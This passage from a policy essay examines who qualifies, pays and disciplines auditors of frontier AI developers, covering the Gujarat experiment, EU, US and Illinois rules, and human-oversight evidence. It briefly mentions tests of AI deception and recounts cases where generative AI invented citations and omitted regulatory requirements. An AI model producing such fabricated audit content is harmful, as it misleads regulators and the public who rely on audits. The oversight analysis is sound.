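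METR has both audited and evaluated Anthropic. Its November report estimated how fast the company was improving its models. No requirement limits that speed, so METR was acting as an evaluator, even though it had more access than most auditors.

Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that presented the company's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that the public had not seen, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then gave its opinion on whether the argument held up. Judging a claim against evidence is much closer to an audit, even though Anthropic wrote the claim. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's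 report, and promised to publish another if the final text materially affected its opinion.

Transluce's pilot falls between the two. Its staff will assess how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, but there is no agreed standard for how well such tests must work. If OpenAI had committed to a minimum detection rate in its framework, the same six weeks of work could produce an audit finding.

A client's control over scope limits what the auditor can conclude. If a developer excludes models that only its staff use, the auditor can still judge the public ones, but must state the exclusion and avoid any conclusion about the company as a whole. Narrowing the scope after the auditor has found something awkward is more serious. A financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an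 adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason.

An assessor can publicly report a refusal only if its contract allows it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Apollo calls that right an essential part of the pilot.

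## Who qualifies, pays and disciplines auditors

Apollo could negotiate the right to report a refusal partly because OpenAI wanted a respected assessor. A less well-known auditor may have to sign whatever contract the company offers. In most certification, and in most AI auditing so far, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year. An auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting a serious failing, but will usually lose nothing by overlooking one, because few people ever check an auditor's work.

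The pressure on an auditor grows when it has few clients. A firm that certifies management systems can survive losing one client among hundreds. There are only about five frontier developers, so a firm that specialises in auditing them could go out of business after two or three harsh reports. Lawmakers can respond by controlling who may audit, who selects and pays the auditor, or who can punish bad work. Most proposals for AI focus on who may audit, although the best evidence suggests that who selects and pays the auditor matters at least as much.

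### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

That evidence comes from a randomised experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the state's environmental regulator and describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator every year. The regulator approved the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

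The researchers took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
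- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers measured their emissions independently. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the false reports are hard to blame on a few dishonest auditors. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

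The experiment shows that vetting auditors is not enough to prevent false reports. Every auditor who filed one under the old system had official approval, which established that they could measure smoke but gave them no reason to report their measurements truthfully. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the results do not show how much each one contributed.

### Which parts would work for AI

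Central payment is the easiest arrangement to carry over to AI. A public body could charge every frontier developer a fee and use the money to pay auditors at rates the developers don't set.

Random assignment is harder for audits of frontier developers. Any approved auditor in Gujarat could measure the same few pollutants at any of several hundred plants. An auditor of a frontier developer may need weeks to learn how the company trains and tests its models, and a random draw could send a biology specialist to examine a model whose main danger is hacking. There are also so few auditors that a developer could guess which one would be assigned. An agency could get much of the benefit by choosing the auditor itself and replacing it after a fixed term. For ordinary products such as the triage assistant, which many vendors sell in similar versions, random assignment could work much as it did in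 Gujarat.

Back-checks suit some AI audits well. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, so a second auditor can repeat the original test on it, whereas a factory's emissions change from hour to hour. The results will vary somewhat, but a statistician can estimate the range. Checking whether the developer ran a required test is easier still, because the second auditor needs only the records.

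A back-check cannot settle whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, because no instrument can show which of two disagreeing auditors is right. Paying auditors for accuracy on this question would be a mistake, because in practice they would be paid for agreeing with whoever checks their work.

The fall in emissions also depended on the Gujarat regulator's power, separate from the experiment, to impose heavy penalties on a polluting plant, including closing it. Plants therefore had reason to fear a truthful report. An equally truthful report on an AI developer will change less if nobody who reads it can act on it.

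### Accreditation and notified bodies

Accreditation is the oldest way to decide who may audit. For ISO/IEC 42001, the accreditation body examines a certification body's procedures and staff, watches some of its audits and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation.

Accreditation is usually voluntary, so a firm without it can still sell the triage vendor a 42001 certificate, and the hospital has to know to look for the accreditation body's mark. Even with accreditation, the vendor still chooses and pays the certification body, which gives that body a conflict of interest. In the United States, where several accreditation bodies compete for business, certification bodies also choose and pay their accreditors, which gives the accreditors the same conflict. EU law avoids this second conflict by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which must not operate for profit.

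Accreditation is currently a poor way to qualify auditors of frontier developers. An accreditation body tests competence in a defined task, but each developer writes its own framework, with its own thresholds and methods. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a firm can audit a management system, but it is weak evidence that the firm can judge the quality of a test of a model's hacking ability.

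The EU AI Act puts a public authority in charge of the auditors, which it calls notified bodies. A notified body must show its national authority that it has competent staff and is independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must also carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. An accreditation certificate is the simplest way to prove most of this, though the Act allows other evidence. The European Commission and other member states can object before the body starts work.

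National authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation, and the Commission can investigate and intervene if they fail to act. An authority that withdraws a designation must also consider what happens to the certificates the body has already issued. This disciplines bodies more strongly than accreditation alone, because a body that loses its designation can no longer do the work.

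But the Act lets the provider choose the notified body, and the provider also pays it. A provider that dislikes one body's reputation for strictness can apply to another, including one in a different country. The Act makes an exception for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, where the provider has no choice and a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The EU evidently saw the danger of letting providers choose in that case, but notified bodies don't assess most high-risk uses or any general-purpose models.

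### A public licence under section 112

Section 112 of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a licence specifically for auditing frontier developers. The Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the Commerce Department, would issue the licences to "independent verification organizations", or verifiers.

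An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would check that developers had fixed faults. The Director could grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown it was independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, could advise on these decisions.

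The draft does not define independence. Under it, the Director must write rules on conflicts of interest, require verifiers to disclose their sources of funding and revenue, and make them audit their own staff and leaders. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a frontier developer, and some still hold shares in one. Rules strict enough to avoid licensing people close to the developers could therefore exclude much of the available talent.

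The draft changes little about who pays for audits. The developer would "retain" a verifier, which presumably means choosing and paying it, as companies do now. Verifiers would pay application and renewal fees, and the Center could charge both verifiers and large developers to recover its costs. The Center could also receive up to $100 million a year from Congress for three years. None of this money is for audits. But since the Center would already be collecting fees from developers, Congress could extend the arrangement to pay verifiers centrally without building a new system.

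A verifier would send its reports to the Director twice a year. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. The public could not obtain them under freedom of information law and would see only the Center's summaries of findings across the industry.

The Director would have to revoke a licence on finding, for example, that:

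- the verifier's plan was materially misleading, or the verifier had departed from it in a way that impaired its work;
- the verifier had lost its independence from the industry;
- technical change had made its methods obsolete;
- models that it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

The Director could also suspend a verifier or discipline it in other ways. These lesser penalties matter because a Director with only three or four verifiers would hesitate to close one.

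A careless verifier would risk little except losing its licence. The draft makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have audited. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The draft also forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but its fines apply only to developers. Without immunity, a single claim after a disaster could bankrupt any firm small enough to specialise in this work, and insurers might refuse to cover it. The EU takes the opposite approach with notified bodies and requires them to have insurance. For catastrophic risks, the American drafters were probably right that few firms would enter the market without protection, but immunity makes it much more important that the Director uses the power to suspend and revoke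 licences.

### How the licence changed in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 six members of the House introduced a revised version as a separate bill. Its lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework in the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking website.

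The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the audit into two jobs. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. This auditor would not need a licence. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and its safeguards were adequate. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences.

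The July bill also protects a verifier from losing its licence when models it examined fail the test, if it identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer's inaction was to blame. Under the June draft, a verifier might have lost its licence over such failures even if it had reported dangerous weaknesses and the developer had ignored its advice. That would have given verifiers a reason to avoid the riskiest developers.

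Reports would also become more public. The verifier would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less opportunity to negotiate the wording before an official sees it. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Federal and state officials who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

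Supporters of the licence like its flexibility. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice.

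Competition could also make audits worse. In Gujarat, auditors competed for customers who wanted favourable readings, and they supplied those readings. Verifiers will compete on the quality of their methods only if developers want quality or the government regularly catches poor work. Revocation after a model has failed may come too late, especially for risks that the bill defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

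### Anthropic's draft without a licence

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

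Anthropic would be one of the companies under evaluation, so it has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the case against licensing is still reasonable. Licensing lets officials decide who may criticise the industry, and an administration could use that power to exclude an evaluator whose findings were inconvenient. Licensing could also delay work already under way, such as METR's at Anthropic, while evaluators wait for approval.

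That case is strongest for developers that would choose a demanding evaluator anyway. A licence matters more for a company that would prefer a lenient evaluator, and without it the government would need another way to stop that company from hiring whomever it liked. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, so the effect on state audit requirements is unsettled.

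### Criteria written into law in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires audits. It sets the criteria for auditors and leaves the developer to apply those criteria.

The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty would not apply to a heavily funded company with little revenue, but the FRONTIER Act might cover that company because its test counts spending as well as revenue.

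From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor must:

- have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models;
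- follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices;
- have no financial interest in the developer, which in turn may have none in the auditor;
- accept no payment that depends on the result.

These criteria are sensible but loose. An accounting firm that once hired a few safety researchers could argue that it has the necessary experience. Unlike financial audits, frontier AI audits have no generally accepted standards. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers an auditor's small shareholding through a pension fund or a developer's gift of computing time to a non-profit evaluator.

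The ban on payment by results addresses the crudest pressure on auditors, but the developer can still apply subtler pressure because it hires an auditor each year and can replace a strict one without giving a reason. A fixed fee would likewise have done little to protect Gujarat's auditors from pressure if the plants had still chosen them.

Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict note-taking or require auditors to read the material on its premises. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

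Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. An agency official who suspected that the auditor had missed something would therefore be working from a text the developer had edited. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows, which would help the official a little.

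A developer that fails to commission an audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act sets no penalties for auditors, and no agency can approve or bar them.

Federal law could replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal requirement that the state agency has designated as equivalent or stricter. The June discussion draft in Congress would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate what happens once a model is in use.

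### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

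*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, describes an accord whose signatories agree to watch for risks, put safeguards in place and have outside auditors or evaluators judge how well the safeguards perform. Internal teams then deal with the risks that the outsiders identify, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response. The commentary points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

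The phrase "auditors or evaluators" weakens the commitment further, because an evaluator need not judge a model against any requirement. A company could therefore comply without an audit. OpenAI cited the accord when it brought in its four assessors, all of which have technical reputations to protect. Another company could apparently meet the same commitment by hiring a consultancy that had never tested a frontier model.

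Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, an American certification body, and Fortune discloses in a note on the article that Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assurance the article discusses. Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman would be well placed to meet such rules, but some of its small technical competitors might not be. Desai's criticism of the accord is still correct, and anyone can check it without trusting Schellman. The remedy deserves more suspicion, because the recommendations let developers keep selecting and paying their auditors, and a firm that depends on fees from the companies it audits is unlikely to propose otherwise.

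The government may yet fill some of the gaps. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could set qualifications for auditors if it had the authority. For now, it seems fair to say, as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) does, that the companies are to "police" themselves.

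| Approach | Who decides whether a firm may audit | Who selects the auditor | Who can discipline the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, though firms can often work without its approval | The company under audit | The accreditation body |
| EU notified bodies | A national authority | The provider, except for certain biometric systems | The national authority or the European Commission |
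| Public licence (section 112) | The Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer, from the list of licensed verifiers | The Director |
| Criteria in a statute (Illinois) | The developer, applying the statutory criteria | The developer | No body named in the Act |
| No criteria (White House accord) | The developer | The developer | No body named so far |

### A profession that barely exists

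All these approaches assume competent auditors are available to hire, but there are very few for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to another proposed framework, which assumes private assessors will emerge "from scratch". The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

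The scale of the work supports the objection. METR's small team at Anthropic needed eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. Section 112 would require two reports a year on each large developer, covering every category of catastrophic risk as well as compliance. Five developers would require ten reports a year, each much broader than METR's.

One reply is to wait for the profession to grow. Illinois gave developers and auditors almost eighteen months. The June draft in Congress would have required audits by licensed verifiers within a year of becoming law, but it set no deadline for the licensing rules, so a developer could have been required to hire a licensed verifier before any existed. The US House of Representatives bill corrects this by giving the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules. Very large developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, starting when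 the first one with spare capacity received its licence. If no suitable firm applied, or if officials were slow to approve one, that year would not start, and the most advanced developers could go without an assessment of adequacy indefinitely. They would still need the simpler compliance audit.

Another reply is that the skills exist but are split between different organisations. Evaluators understand how models behave, while audit firms know how to examine records, test internal controls and manage conflicts of interest. Desai concedes that neither kind of experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract specialised work. The verifier would remain responsible for the whole assessment, and the subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. For instance, an audit firm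 could hire a small laboratory to test for biological risks. Subcontracting looks like the quickest way to build capacity, provided the firm that signs the report understands the subcontractor's work well enough to question it.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number and capacity of licensed verifiers, barriers to entering the market and any threats to verifiers' independence. Congress would at least learn early if the market was failing to develop.

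Government assessors would avoid the commercial conflict, since they do not need a developer's business. They could still face political pressure, and they would need enough staff to keep up. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, developers would have to submit models for federal evaluation before release. But the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then be little better than a lenient private auditor. With five developers to cover, though, the government could reasonably begin by doing some assessments itself while private firms gain experience, and later keep a small team to check the firms' work.

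### When an auditor misses a broken rule

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a framework requires an outside hacking test before staff may use a model. An auditor reports that the developer has complied. Six months later, an employee reveals that the developer skipped the test for two models. The auditor had the test logs but never opened them.

In Illinois, the attorney general could seek a penalty from the developer for breaking its own framework. The auditor would face no penalty under the Act. If the auditor was an accounting firm, a professional body might investigate it, but a specialist AI evaluator would probably not belong to a profession with such a body. The developer could hire the same auditor again the following year, and the auditor could cite the extra year of experience as evidence of competence.

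Under section 112, the Director could demand the supporting materials that the verifier must keep for five years, and see what the verifier had failed to examine. The Director could also order a second audit to reproduce the findings, then suspend or revoke the licence.

The FRONTIER Act would be weaker in this case because it splits the audit into two jobs and has an unlicensed auditor check whether the developer followed its framework. The government could fine the developer for breaking its framework, but the auditor that missed the breach would have no licence to revoke. A very large developer's licensed verifier might notice the missing tests while assessing the safeguards, though that would not be its main task. Congress could fix this by requiring a licence for both jobs, or by letting the Under Secretary bar a compliance auditor after serious negligence.

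In each case the truth came out only because an employee spoke up. None of these laws or bills requires anyone to repeat a random sample of audits, as Gujarat's experiment did for about a fifth of the readings. Section 112 comes closest by letting the Director order a second audit to "reproduce or validate" findings, but the Director would probably do so only when something already looked wrong. With about ten reports a year, a fifth would be two, chosen at random and redone after the verifiers had submitted them. Under that rule, the auditor in this case would have had a good reason to open the logs.

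## Human reviewers: three different jobs under one name

A colleague who read the auditor's file before the report went out might have noticed that it contained nothing from the test logs. That colleague would have been a human reviewer. In AI safety the title covers three jobs:

- A decision reviewer works for a certification body and checks the audit file before the body issues a certificate.
- An operational overseer checks the outputs of an AI system in use and can override them.
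- An evidence checker verifies audit evidence, or an audit conclusion, that an AI produced.

The triage vendor could truthfully tell the hospital that a human reviews its assistant even if one person at the certification body read a single file about it in March and nobody has looked at a ranking since. Anyone who promises human review in a contract or policy should therefore specify which of the three jobs they mean.

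### The decision reviewer in a certification body

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the people who decide whether to grant a management-system certificate must not have carried out the audit. Under ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, neither the people who make the decision nor those who review the test results and inspection reports beforehand may have taken part in the evaluation.

The rule guards against ordinary human weakness more than fraud. Auditors who spend a week with a vendor's engineers may come to like them, and by the last day the auditors have usually told the vendor what to expect. Someone who never met the engineers can more easily ask why the auditors accepted four test results after requesting five.

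Some schemes give the two jobs separate titles. The Dutch standards body NEN runs the Safety Culture Ladder, which certifies companies on their attitudes to working safely. According to NEN's *Auditors and lead auditors*, auditors carry out the audit, assess the results, write the report and recommend whether to certify. Assessors decide whether to issue or renew the certificate. Both must work for a certification body that NEN has declared competent, but the body may hire either from outside.

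The auditors and the assessor are different people, but the client still pays the body that employs them both. The assessor also depends on what the auditors put in the file. If they write that the vendor tested its assistant on every age group but don't attach the results, the assessor has no reason to object and can't see that only fourteen patients were over 80. A certification body could cheaply strengthen the review by having the assessor choose and open a few original records in every file.

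### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The operational overseer's job is harder because they make judgments all day, and each may affect someone within minutes. Under the EU AI Act, the provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign people to oversee it. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

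According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build safeguards into the system and can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The triage vendor might build in a warning that appears when a patient differs greatly from those in the test data. It might also instruct hospitals to have a nurse recheck every patient over 80 whom the assistant places in the lower half of the queue.

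The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. In outline, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
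- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the vendor some discretion. The second item is the weakest because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, and people who know about the bias may still show it. A vendor might also argue that a sentence in the manual is enough to meet this requirement.

The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires the deployer to use overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital is otherwise free to organise its own staff. Article 26 does not mention time, and it does not protect an overseer who stops a system that turns out to have been right. A careful hospital would take "support" to include both time and this protection, but one short of nurses could read the word more narrowly.

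Paperwork can hide the difference. Companies point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person had eight minutes to do it or had ever overridden anything.

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that this is the only place where the Act prescribes a number of people, and that a second person who just countersigns the first person's decision does not satisfy the rule. EU or national lawmakers can exempt some police, migration, border and asylum uses if they consider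 two checks disproportionate.

### Green's objection and the experiments

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies of this general kind and argued that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies assign to them. Second, the policies do harm as a result. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it could not defend on its merits by promising that a person will check the output, and the agency and the vendor can later blame that person.

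The first claim can be tested by experiment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received sound suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

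Doctors given sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors were free to ignore the suggestions and had about twelve minutes a case, far longer than a triage nurse usually gets. Even with training and time to think, they let many errors through. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

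Bias is hard to catch for a different reason. Each biased recommendation can look reasonable by itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. The 90% comes from the most extreme condition, and participants were not defending their choices to an employer, so the effect at work may be smaller.

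Overseers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in the patients, could explain part of the fall.

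Human oversight can still help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Models have improved a lot since those experiments, so a human check will probably add less on routine cases than it did then. It should still add something when the overseer has information the system lacks, such as when a nurse can see that a patient has turned grey since answering the assistant's questions.

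### Elish's objection and the replies

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame after an accident, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. They believed that a relief valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

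The triage assistant could easily produce the same result. If it places a patient with a heart attack ninth in the queue and a nurse accepts the ranking, the hospital's log will contain the nurse's name and the time. The product director who accepted lower accuracy for older patients works at another company, and the nurse has probably never heard of that decision.

Defenders of the Act can reply to Green that it does not treat human oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management. That is a fair reading of the text, but for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own system, so the provider also judges how much risk remains and whether a human can deal with it.

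Others accept the evidence and try to specify when oversight works. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose that the overseer needs enough power over the system, adequate knowledge of what is happening, self-control and the right intentions. These four conditions are useful because a deployer can check at least the first two before relying on an overseer.

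Green does not want to remove people from decisions either, but he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He therefore disagrees with the Act about whether a deployer must demonstrate that a competent, trained person will catch errors. The Act lets the deployer assume it. Green has the better case, because the experiments give a hospital good reason to test its nurses' ability to catch errors, and it can do so in an afternoon.

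Elish's argument also needs a limit, because some overseers have real control and are careless. If nobody could ever blame them, they would have less reason to check. Blame should depend on what the overseer could have noticed and done, which an investigator has to establish in each case.

### When an AI does the audit work

Evidence checkers are becoming more important because audit firms are handing more of their work to AI. *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Cherry Hill Advisory began selling external quality assessments done by a team of mostly AI agents. These assessments are outside reviews of an organisation's internal audit department. The quality of an assessment by such a team depends heavily on its few human members.

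In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about US$290,000 for an assurance review it had written for the Australian government. The report cited publications that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. An outside academic found the errors after publication, so whatever checks Deloitte made beforehand had missed them. In the opinion article *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, Germer (2026) treats such failures at large firms as support for wider doubts about AI in auditing. But these failures are at least as much a failure of human checking, since looking up a reference takes a minute.

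The clearest official statement about such checks comes from drug manufacturing. On 2 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. It was the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026).

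FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) records that the owner had used AI agents to write the company's product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each drug. US rules require a manufacturer's quality unit, the staff who approve or reject materials and products, to approve specifications and procedures too. According to ISPE, a professional body for pharmaceutical engineers, Purolea's quality unit did not independently review the AI's documents. The documents needed review by someone with the knowledge and authority to reject them.

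Proofreading alone would not have been enough. Inspectors found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification requires. The owner said she had not known of this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. A checker can question a wrong number on the page, but to notice a missing requirement they have to know the rules independently of the AI. Ideally, they should write down what the document must contain before reading it.

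The AI was only one of Purolea's problems. Inspectors also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. A company run like that might have written poor procedures without any AI, so the case is weak evidence about how often AI-generated documents go wrong. It is more useful as an example of the human review the FDA requires. If the company resumes production, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear every AI output or recommendation that it uses in meeting its manufacturing duties. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, reports an attorney's view that the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI.

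AI can also overwhelm the person checking. Saram Consulting's *How Auditors Are Tackling AI in Life Sciences* (2026) reports that the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has received AI-written replies to its inspections that cited nonexistent regulations and guidance. One reply about a patient-safety failing ran to 90 pages and took inspectors more than 20 hours to review, instead of the usual four or so. Saram sells AI compliance software and has an interest in dramatizing the problem, but the figures are plausible, because a company can produce another 50 pages with almost no effort and the inspector still has to read them.

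An evidence checker can keep the work manageable on factual questions by sampling. Suppose an AI reads 4,000 test records for an auditor and misreads 5% of them. If the checker opens 20 original records at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 60 records, the chance is about 95%. The sample must include records the AI passed as well as those it flagged, because wrongly passing a record is the more dangerous error.

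### How well models judge expert work

Sampling does not help with a conclusion such as "these safeguards are adequate", because there is no original record to compare it with. The nearest evidence on whether AI can make such judgments is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Choosing between proposals differs from auditing a developer, but both require weighing an argument without a known correct answer.

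An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart.

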